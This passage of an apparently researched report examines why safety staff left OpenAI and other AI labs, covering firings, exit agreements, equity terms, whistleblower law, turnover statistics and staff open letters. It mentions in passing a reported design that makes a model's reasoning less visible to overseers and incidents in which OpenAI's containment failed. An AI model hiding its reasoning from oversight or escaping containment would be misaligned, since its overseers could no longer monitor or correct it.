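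### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. The table omits them because they did not choose to leave, but their dispute with the company involves some of the same issues as Robinson's essay.

OpenAI said publicly that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said in Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that talking to METR was his job.

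The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, partly through disappearing messages. The inquiry reportedly began after a September article about a design in Astra that makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. The researchers deny breaking any rules. They had campaigned inside the company to keep models' reasoning open to inspection.

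Both sides could be partly right. An employee may share confidential material because he thinks safety requires it, and a company may enforce a legitimate rule more readily against people who have been inconvenient. OpenAI has not published its evidence. Either way, the firings could discourage colleagues from speaking up, as the researchers fear, because staff can't easily tell which conversations with outsiders might get them fired.

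### What the charges about safety share, and what can be checked

Leike, Kokotajlo, Zarkesh and Robinson mostly blame their leaders' priorities. They don't accuse colleagues of indifference, and they hardly mention investors in their complaints. Leike and Robinson say product launches took precedence over careful work, while Zarkesh attributes the pressure to rival labs. A need for revenue could explain both pressures, but that is an inference from what they wrote.

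Leike and Robinson made their complaints more than two years apart, under different heads of safety, so one bad manager or one quarrel is less likely to explain them. The similar wording of some accounts is weaker evidence than it seems. Landymore mentions another former member of the Superalignment team who said that OpenAI was "prioritizing getting out newer, shinier products". That former member may have noticed the same problem independently or borrowed Leike's phrase.

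Some of what the four said can be checked:

| Claim | What supports it | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leike's team lacked computing power | About six anonymous sources told Fortune that it received far less than OpenAI had promised | OpenAI has published no budget figures |
| OpenAI would not act responsibly around AGI (Kokotajlo) | Nothing yet settles it | It is a prediction, and people disagree about what counts as AGI |
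| Anthropic weakened a safety commitment under competitive pressure (Zarkesh) | Its February 2026 rules made pausing depend partly on its lead over rivals | Whether the old commitment would have made anyone safer |
| OpenAI's containment failed more than once (Robinson) | OpenAI acknowledged both incidents, and METR investigated the first | Whether more redundancy would have stopped them |
| OpenAI lacks staff with experience of aviation or nuclear safety (Robinson) | His own experience over three and a half years | OpenAI could refute it by naming such people |

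The claims that can be checked, which concern particular resources, rules and accidents, have held up fairly well. But each writer also draws a broader conclusion about how much care is enough. Robinson said that OpenAI was failing to reach the level of care "that I believe is needed". Someone who thinks AI is much less dangerous than he does could accept every fact he gave and still think OpenAI was careful enough.

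## Equity and exit agreements

Staff at a young AI lab often receive most of their expected pay as equity, so a researcher who resigns may have most of their savings in the company they want to criticise. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI has since dropped the threat and released most of the people who signed, but the old contracts make it hard to interpret former employees' statements or silence.

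### How OpenAI paid its staff

In its capped-profit years, OpenAI paid staff in profit participation units, or PPUs. Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, describe these as essentially rights to OpenAI's future profits. According to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a leaflet from the wealth manager Aspiriant, PPU holders had nothing to pay, whereas employees with share options must pay a set price to turn them into shares. As OpenAI had no profits to share, a PPU was worth only what an investor would pay for it. Newer grants are restricted stock units, which are promises of ordinary shares.

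Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's stock pay averages $1.5 million per employee and equals nearly half its revenue. Grants this large discourage staff from moving to competitors before the equity vests. According to Built In, OpenAI has removed a six-month wait before new staff begin to vest, so recruits who dislike what they find give up less by leaving early.

### Who could sell, and how much

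Google employees can sell their vested shares on the stock market. OpenAI's staff have to wait for a tender offer, and the company's documents once gave it complete discretion over who could take part.

OpenAI had held three tender offers by June 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). In at least two of them, current employees could sell up to $10 million of equity, while former employees could sell only up to $2 million. Former employees also typically sold months later than current ones. OpenAI said everyone had received the same price.

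People who had joined competitors sold their OpenAI equity through separate private transactions. OpenAI said it had to give everyone in a tender offer the same information, including financial details it did not want competitors to see. That is a reasonable concern, but the arrangement left safety researchers who moved to another lab especially dependent on OpenAI's goodwill.

OpenAI could also force leavers to sell their units back at "fair market value". Former staff worried about this clause because they had told the tax authorities that their units had a fair market value of $0 when they received them. The company said it had never cancelled vested equity or bought any back for nothing. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball", but that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over repurchases.

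OpenAI changed these rules later that month. It would now let current and former employees take part equally in its annual tender offers, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). It also removed the forced-repurchase clause and included people working for competitors, according to Real Estate Rhythms' brief summary of the same news, *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies*.

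Former staff took part in later sales. About 400 current and former employees were eligible to sell up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock to SoftBank in December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. The August 2025 offer was open to current and former employees who had spent at least two years at the company, according to Fortune (2025).

### What the exit papers said

Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreement on 17 May 2024. It forbade former employees from ever criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to the passage Willison quotes. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* says that OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2017, and that signatories took on unlimited personal liability for harm they later caused to its finances or reputation.

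Under OpenAI's documents, departing employees had 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, however, the papers expired after seven days, which left very little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk several million dollars. One employee asked for another week to review them, and OpenAI refused. It told another who wanted more time that not signing "could impact your equity".

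One former employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign. OpenAI then sent him new papers that threatened to exclude him from future tender offers. He would still own his units but might have to wait years for another chance to sell them. OpenAI could therefore put almost as much pressure on him as if it had threatened to cancel the units.

The threat to take away vested equity was much less common than OpenAI's discretion over sales. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

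### Altman's apology and the release

Altman apologised the day after Vox's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then obtained the incorporation papers of the company that manages OpenAI's employee equity. The papers let OpenAI cancel the vested equity of departing employees who did not sign a release, and reduce a dismissed employee's holding to zero. Because these clauses gave OpenAI several separate ways to punish people who left, it is harder to believe they were a drafting mistake. Altman had signed the papers in April 2023, but chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't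 prove that he knew about the clauses.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers. It also released former staff from clauses they had already signed, except mutual ones, in which OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. Senior people are more likely to have negotiated mutual clauses, so some of the best-informed former employees may still have been bound.

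The exit agreements also damaged trust in OpenAI's leaders. One employee who resigned that June wrote on the company's internal Slack that his trust in them had been "completely broken". He asked Altman how people could trust him to develop AGI safely when he had failed at the more basic task of not threatening departing staff.

### What Kokotajlo gave up

Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. In an online discussion, he wrote that the equity he was giving up was hard to value but would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth, including the equity itself, which is more than five times everything else they owned. He was not yet sure what he would want to say about OpenAI, and he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

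OpenAI's May message implies that he kept his vested units, since it covered people who had not signed. But when he decided not to sign, he had good reason to think he was giving them up.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher receives a grant worth $6 million that vests evenly over four years and doesn't change in value. After two years she has $3 million vested, $3 million unvested and $500,000 in other savings. She thinks OpenAI is neglecting safety.

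| Her choice | Equity at risk before May 2024 | Equity at risk after June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resign, sign if asked and keep quiet | $3 million unvested | $3 million unvested |
| Resign and criticise OpenAI | All $6 million | $3 million unvested |
| Stay, criticise OpenAI and get fired | All $6 million | $3 million unvested |

Resigning costs her $3 million in every case. Before the change, speaking out after resigning could cost her a further $3 million, or about 86% of what she would otherwise have left. If she had put the chance of OpenAI carrying out its threat at only one in ten, her expected loss from speaking out would have been $300,000. She might still have kept quiet, because few people would take even a small risk of losing most of their wealth.

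If OpenAI had excluded her from tender offers, she would have had $3 million of units that she couldn't sell. OpenAI is still private, so she might still be waiting. Even if she had signed, she could have sold only $2 million in the next offer under the old limit.

After the change, she can resign and speak without risking her vested equity under the exit papers. She would still lose money if her criticism lowered OpenAI's value, but a 1% fall would cost her only $30,000. Current employees now face much more financial pressure than former employees do, because they could lose their unvested shares if OpenAI fired them.

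### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the companies. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

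They asked the companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity
- to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let staff raise concerns in public while protecting trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

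All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, though OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement clause less than two weeks earlier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The difference fits the worked example, in which people still at the company have the most to lose. But staff can want anonymity for other reasons, such as keeping good relations with colleagues.

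The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because someone must decide when the other processes have failed. A signatory could answer that companies can avoid public disclosures by first creating a good process, which the letter accepts that staff should then use. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, also distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential material such as internal discussions. The distinction is useful but can be hard to apply, as in the dispute over the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026.

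OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society, according to CNBC (2024). It did not accept any of the four requests in that reply.

### Whistleblower law

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC, the stock-market regulator, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. American rules forbid companies from stopping people reporting possible securities violations to the SEC, which can pay whistleblowers part of the penalties it collects. According to Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs*, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive their right to this money, and they wanted a fine for each improper agreement.

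Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) took up the complaint and, on 1 August, asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how often employees had asked its permission to give information to federal authorities. Securities law can protect someone who reports that a lab misled its investors about safety, but it is less useful to someone who thinks a lab is taking a dangerous risk that is lawful and fully disclosed.

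California addressed part of this gap in September 2025 with SB 53, a law on the safety of frontier AI. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to act, and labs can't use contracts to stop them. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

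SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon trained models for most of his time at Anthropic, so he might not have qualified. The letter's signatories also wanted protection for people who take their concerns to the press or the public, which the law doesn't provide. A general complaint that all the labs are racing might not count as reporting a specific danger either. Grassley proposed a broader federal bill in May 2025 that would have covered contractors and former employees.

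### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms in some of its severance agreements, as co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He said the company was removing these terms and would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns. Companies usually offer severance pay on top of what an employee has already earned, so refusing it costs less than losing vested equity.

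Google DeepMind has less power over departing employees' equity than OpenAI had, because shares in its parent company, Alphabet, trade on the stock market. A researcher who resigned would normally still have to keep the company's information confidential.

### Leaving before the shares vest

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, before the six months staff needed for any equity to vest, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If his equity had been worth $1.5 million a year, the average at OpenAI, staying two more months would have earned him $750,000 in shares, though his actual grant may have been larger or smaller. Losing the equity barely affected his decision, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

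His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right about the danger. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so he had a financial interest in the industry. But he criticised both companies, which was unlikely to benefit him financially.

Owning equity doesn't always keep people quiet. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 of shares that he could not sell until after a listing and a lock-up. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that within a day he publicly called the frontier labs overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell when they could, even though his shares were a large part of his net worth. However, his complaint was about the share price, not safety, and he was starting a business that would sell training data to the labs.

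### How a listing changes the incentives

A stock-market listing ends a lab's control over who can buy its employees' shares, but not immediately. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use trading plans that set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, twice the legal minimum.

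According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, former Anthropic employees are on the same early release schedule as current ones, unlike in OpenAI's old tender offers.

Critics who still own shares can see how the market reacts to what they say, but the price also moves a lot for other reasons. Anthropic's shares fell from $111.50 to $88.30 in their first two days of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Someone with 10,000 shares would have lost $232,000 on paper. Any loss from one former employee's criticism may be too small to matter much compared with swings of that size.

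When a lab lists its shares, its employees also gain protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 for reporting fraud against shareholders. Such fraud could include false statements about safety in a prospectus.

### How the contracts bias the public record

Suppose 20 safety researchers leave a lab, and ten of them think it is neglecting safety. If their contracts silence eight of those ten, outsiders hear two complaints and may assume that the other 18 were satisfied. Outsiders could easily make this mistake about OpenAI before May 2024, because departing employees who signed an exit agreement could not say that they had signed one.

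Once the exit papers became public, people could overestimate the number of critics by assuming that everyone who left quietly was a critic silenced by the papers. Several safety researchers left OpenAI later in 2024, after it had dropped the clause, and still did not accuse it of neglecting safety. This suggests that the exit papers were not the only reason earlier leavers stayed silent, though the later leavers may still have wanted to protect friendships, careers or the value of their shares.

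In a proposed court brief in April 2025, twelve other former staff accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them (Fortune, 2025). Some of them might have stayed silent under the old exit agreement, but the plan to end the nonprofit's control also gave them a new reason to object.

The people who speak publicly also probably have more severe complaints than the average leaver, because under the old terms, refusing to sign made sense mainly for someone who had very strong objections or could afford the loss. Critics who join another lab may own shares in a competitor, and leavers who keep their old shares have a reason to praise the company. Statements that go against the speaker's financial interests, such as Kokotajlo's, are therefore the best evidence of what former staff believe, but they are too few to show what most leavers think.

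## Whether commercial conversion drives mission-driven staff away

A count of departures is more useful than public statements for judging whether commercial conversion drives staff away, because it includes people who left quietly. But the counts for AI labs are poor, and the only one that covers safety staff separately predates OpenAI's recapitalization.

### What would count as an answer

To test whether commercial conversion drives mission-driven staff away, a researcher could compare departure rates before and after each change in a lab's structure. She would need a list of everyone at the lab, with their teams, when they joined and left, and whether they resigned or were dismissed. At OpenAI, she could test four dates: the creation of the capped-profit company in March 2019, the plan of 27 December 2024 to end nonprofit control, the decision of 5 May 2025 to keep it, and the recapitalization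 of 28 October 2025.

A rise in departures after one of these dates would not prove that the conversion caused it, because rivals might have raised their pay in the same month. If the annual departure rate rose from 15% to 30% among safety staff and from 15% to 25% among everyone else, ten of the 15 extra percentage points would reflect something that affected the whole company, and only five would be particular to safety staff. Even those five might come from another event, such as the closure of a team. Comparison with a similar lab that kept its legal form would help to rule out causes common to the industry.

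Staff may also leave when they hear rumours of a change, months before it happens. The people who object most strongly tend to leave first, so a later conversion might cause few resignations because few objectors are left.

### A normal rate of departure

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used public LinkedIn profiles to estimate what share of each company's recruits were still there at the end of their second year. The last column below gives this as a yearly rate, assuming the same fraction left in each of the two years.

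| Company | Legal form at the time | Still there after two years | Implied yearly turnover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | PBC | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | Ordinary company | 64% | 20% |

A rate of 20% a year is therefore a reasonable round number for OpenAI. It may slightly overstate voluntary departures in the industry, since Meta announced about 21,000 job cuts between November 2022 and March 2023, and many of the people who left the company were laid off. SignalFire (2026) gives a yearly rate of only about 9% for engineers at 12 large technology companies, but that probably includes many long-serving engineers, who tend to change jobs less often than recent recruits.

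The companies' ranking on retention does not follow their legal structure. OpenAI was the only company in the table controlled by a nonprofit, yet it kept fewer of its recruits than DeepMind, which belongs to Google. Contracts may explain some of this. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's rivals were using strict noncompete agreements to keep researchers.

These figures also can't show the effect of the October 2025 recapitalization. The recruits had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so their first two years ended well before it. They worked in every part of each company, so a safety group of a few dozen people would barely affect the total. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are still too small and young for their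 retention to be easy to assess.

### The 2024 count of OpenAI's safety staff

The best-known count comes from Kokotajlo, who said in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI and only about 16 were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" while the company turned towards products.

With a yearly turnover of 20%, six of the 30 would be expected to leave in a year. If each person decided independently, the chance that at least 14 would leave is the sum, for every k from 14 to 30, of:

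C(30, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(30−k)

Here C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 30. The sum is about 0.0009, or roughly 1 in 1,100. The answer depends heavily on the normal rate:

| Yearly turnover | Expected leavers out of 30 | Chance of 14 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9% | 2.7 | About 1 in 12 million |
| 20% | 6 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 30% | 9 | About 1 in 25 |
| 40% | 12 | About 2 in 7 |

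The departures Kokotajlo described happened during 2024, over at most about eight months. A 20% yearly turnover rate would predict only four departures in that time, so ordinary turnover is a poor explanation if the decisions to leave were independent.

The departures were not independent of one another. Sutskever and Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, resigned within hours of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team. Everyone on it lost their managers and their project in the same week. Colleagues also share information, compare offers and sometimes follow a respected leader to a new employer.

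If the 30 people formed five groups of six, and each group had a 20% chance of leaving together in a given year, the expected number of leavers would still be six. But three groups would make 18 leavers, and the chance of at least three groups leaving would be about 6%, over 60 times higher than for 30 people deciding independently. Members of real teams are less likely to all leave together, so the true chance probably lies between the two. The calculation suggests that something affected the safety staff as a group, but it can't show whether that was OpenAI's legal form, its priorities or the loss of two leaders.

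The source of the count also matters, because Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April and was one of its strongest critics. Goldman notes that Kokotajlo could not speak to the reasons for all the resignations. He gave round numbers, and Goldman's article doesn't list the 30 people or define who belonged to the group. Some members of the disbanded Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. If Kokotajlo had counted three of them as gone, only 11 people would actually have left, and the chance of at least that many departures would rise from 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 40.

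Published names suggest that Kokotajlo's total was roughly right. Goldman lists eight people who left besides Sutskever and Leike, among them Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Schulman. Fortune (2024) had already named Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, which brings the count to 13. OpenAI had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information, so at least one of the 13 did not give up on the company. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record but did not dispute the numbers.

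Later articles made the count sound firmer and larger. Goldman wrote that "nearly half" of the staff had gone, which fits 14 out of 30. Obsolete's *End of an Era* cites Fortune's August report for "more than half". The number comes from one former employee, but readers who see it in several places may think that several people counted.

### Hiring and departures in 2025 and 2026

More recent data cover research and engineering staff as a whole. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the data company Zeki of 20,900 of these staff at ten companies. In 2025, the year of its recapitalization, OpenAI hired 5.7 people for every one who left, compared with 22 at Anthropic and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026.

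A high ratio of hires to departures may mean that few people are leaving or that a company is growing fast. Zeki also found that OpenAI's research and engineering staff had grown by about 97% a year since 2022. If a lab grows from 100 people to 197 in a year and hires 5.7 for each one who leaves, about 21 people leave and 118 join. The same calculation for Anthropic, which grew by 152% a year, gives about seven departures per 100 people employed at the start of the year. These results are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025 alone.

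OpenAI's 21 per 100 is close to the 18% yearly turnover implied by SignalFire's earlier figures. These rates show no sign that researchers in general left in large numbers around the recapitalization. Many safety staff could still have resigned then without it showing in a total this large.

Hiring may have changed OpenAI more than resignations did. In the example, 60% of the staff at the end of the year are newcomers, so a lab growing at that speed can lose much of its original character even if hardly anyone quits in protest. According to Obsolete, OpenAI grew from 770 employees when it dismissed Altman in November 2023 to 1,700 by October 2024. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing someone familiar with Amodei's thinking, that he was also concerned about recruits who came to Anthropic for the money and not the mission.

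### The former employees' brief

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit arguing that the nonprofit had to keep control, which is direct evidence that the company's legal form had mattered to them. Most had held jobs related to AI safety or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). The group included Kokotajlo, Adler, Campbell, Saunders, Wu and Todor Markov.

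Former OpenAI employees who backed Musk's lawsuit said the company's executives had repeatedly stressed how important its nonprofit structure was to the mission, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). They also said the structure had helped with recruitment. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that some people had turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep development ethical. If so, they accepted OpenAI's offer partly in exchange for a promise about who would control the company. The former employees' lawyer, Lawrence Lessig of Harvard, wrote that conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders", in a passage quoted by NBC San Diego.

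The former employees also argued that control mattered for safety. If a careful rival came close to building AGI, they said, shareholders would not want OpenAI to keep its Charter's promise to help that rival, because a company about to lose the race would gain most by catching up, even if it had to cut corners.

Markov went further in his own declaration, calling the Charter a "smoke screen" that had attracted and kept idealistic people while doing nothing to restrain OpenAI's growth. He had lost trust in Altman over the exit agreements, and concluded that Altman was probably lying about other important matters too. OpenAI replied that its business was becoming a PBC like Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". Markov worked at Anthropic, so he had a professional interest in a competitor. But he held much of his savings in OpenAI shares, and he told Goldman that he stood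 to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

The brief is stronger evidence about why people joined than about why they left. All twelve had left by the end of 2024, and OpenAI did not publish its plan until 27 December. They can't have resigned in response to the completed conversion, though some may have heard that it was coming. The twelve are also a small, self-selected group. At least four of them had signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024, and former staff also signed the Not For Private Gain letter less than two weeks after the brief. Fortune reported that Lessig signed it too. Adding up the signatures on all three documents would count some people two or three times.

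### Loyalty, timing and destinations

About 97% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter backing Altman against the nonprofit's board in November 2023. They had many reasons to sign, but a workforce that cared above all about nonprofit control would probably not have signed in such numbers. Some signatories objected to Altman's plans a year later. Brundage was among the earliest to sign, according to Obsolete, and later criticized the conversion. Another signatory told Obsolete that they had changed their mind after learning more.

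Most of the prominent departures also came too early for the 2025 conversion to have caused them. Anthropic's founders left in 2020 and 2021, and Kokotajlo, Sutskever, Leike and Schulman left between April and August 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that only three of OpenAI's 11 co-founders remained by that September. The case is less clear for Brundage, Weng, Campbell and Adler. They left after 9 October, when Delaware's attorney general opened a review in response to news of OpenAI's plans, but none of them gave those plans as the main reason for leaving.

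The first conversion, in 2019, came early enough to have contributed to all these departures, but many of the people who left in 2024 had joined after it. Kokotajlo, for example, arrived in 2022, when Microsoft was already a large investor. He accepted working for a company that had investors but was controlled by a nonprofit. He and others objected to how the company behaved, and later to the prospect of the nonprofit losing control of it.

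Many people who left then joined Anthropic, which sells AI and depends on investors. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to one. If SignalFire compared raw numbers, lab size would explain part of the gap, because a lab with four times as many engineers would lose four times as many to its rival even if engineers at both were equally eager to switch. SignalFire attributed some of the difference to Anthropic being "the hot new startup".

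The move to Anthropic is strong evidence that these people didn't reject commercial labs in general, but weaker evidence that conversion didn't matter to them. Someone can accept a job at a commercial company and still feel betrayed when a nonprofit becomes more like one. Anthropic had been a public benefit corporation from the beginning, so it had no earlier promise of nonprofit control to break.

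### Four explanations

Four explanations are common, and each predicts a different pattern of departures.

| Main cause | What a full record of departures would show |
| --- | --- |
| Legal form | Resignations rise after December 2024, when OpenAI planned to end nonprofit control, and fall after May 2025, when it agreed to keep it |
| Product priorities | Resignations follow disputes over testing and computing power, including at labs whose legal form hasn't changed |
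| Distrust of leaders | Resignations follow events that damaged trust, and people are willing to join other commercial labs |
| Better offers | Resignations follow rises in pay elsewhere, and other researchers leave as readily as safety staff |

Legal form has the least support as a direct cause of resignations, although its influence on recruitment is well documented. Leike called the restructuring plan "not what I signed up for", but he had left seven months before OpenAI published it. Axios cites a report by The Information that Weng, OpenAI's former vice-president for safety, was rejoining the company in the summer of 2026, after the conversion, to work on AI that helps to improve AI. A PBC was evidently acceptable to her, but one person's return proves little about others.

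Product priorities fit the complaints of 2024 much better. Besides the dispute over computing power, Fortune (2024) reported that staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its release, and that Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish.

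DeepMind is a rough test, because it has belonged to Google since 2014 and never went through a conversion, yet it had a similar quarrel. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind had also tightened its publishing rules, delaying some papers that might help competitors by six months. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, names 29 authors, 13 of whom have left.

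That is almost the same fraction as in Kokotajlo's count, but it took about five years, while OpenAI's safety staff shrank by nearly half in eight months. A shift towards products can evidently drive researchers out of a lab even when its legal form stays the same. The difference in speed suggests that OpenAI had another problem in 2024. Most of the researchers who left DeepMind were attached to open-ended science rather than safety, so their reasons are only partly comparable.

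Distrust of leaders may well be the additional problem. Kokotajlo had begun to think about leaving before the board dismissed Altman. He told Goldman that the removal of directors who cared about AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal", and that Altman and Brockman seemed to him to have been consolidating power since then. Markov lost trust because of the exit agreements. Distrust would also explain why Anthropic was popular, since people could do similar work there, in a similar kind of company, under leaders they trusted more. However, the effect of distrust is hard to separate from that of legal form. Staff who had relied on the nonprofit's board saw it lose within five days, so they had less reason to rely on the legal structure, whatever its documents said.

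Better offers explain much of the movement between labs. Axios reports that some researchers want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a listing, and that others fear their bargaining power will shrink once AI can do more of their work. Researchers also care about computing power and influence. According to Zeki's data, 25% of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta is not known for putting safety first, so probably not all of those who left were looking for a more careful employer.

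Pay is a poor explanation for why some safety staff left OpenAI. Kokotajlo left for a nonprofit and expected to lose most of his family's wealth, and Campbell, Brundage and Adler also went to nonprofit or independent work. Leike's and Schulman's motives are harder to judge because they went to Anthropic, which could offer valuable shares as well as a better place for alignment research.

The four explanations can also be stages of one process. A lab that needs billions of dollars has to sell products, which then compete with safety research for people and chips. Researchers who lose out may stop trusting the managers who made those decisions. Meanwhile, investors ask for a simpler legal form. On this account, the need for capital caused both the conversion and many of the resignations, so they would occur close together even if the conversion itself drove nobody away. For 2024, product priorities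 and distrust together fit the evidence best. The brief suggests that the legal form mattered earlier, when it persuaded people to join, and the main effect of losing it may be that some people no longer apply.

### Staff who stay and press for change

Resignations can also give a misleading idea of how many people are worried. On 28 July 2026, employees of several labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development means using AI systems to do AI research, which could make progress much faster and harder to supervise.

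The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, all from people working at companies that build frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories would make up about 6% of the research and engineering workforce that Zeki tracks if they all belonged to it. The true share is probably lower, since some worked at smaller labs or in other jobs. Even so, they outnumbered the former employees behind the brief by more than a hundred to one.

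Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the signatories. He had quit in November 2023 in protest at Altman's dismissal and came back with him, so a person can be loyal to Altman and also worried about the speed of AI. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed too.

Signing the letter carried little risk for these people. They asked a government, rather than their employers, for the ability to slow down if necessary, and did not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Amodei signed the letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. An employee who publicly agrees with the chief executive isn't taking much of a risk. The request also suits the labs because none of them thinks it can slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

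Another letter was a harder test of whether staff will oppose their own employers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at the two companies urged them to resist American military pressure to loosen limits on how it could use AI. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place. These employees asked their managers to give up business, and did so without resigning.
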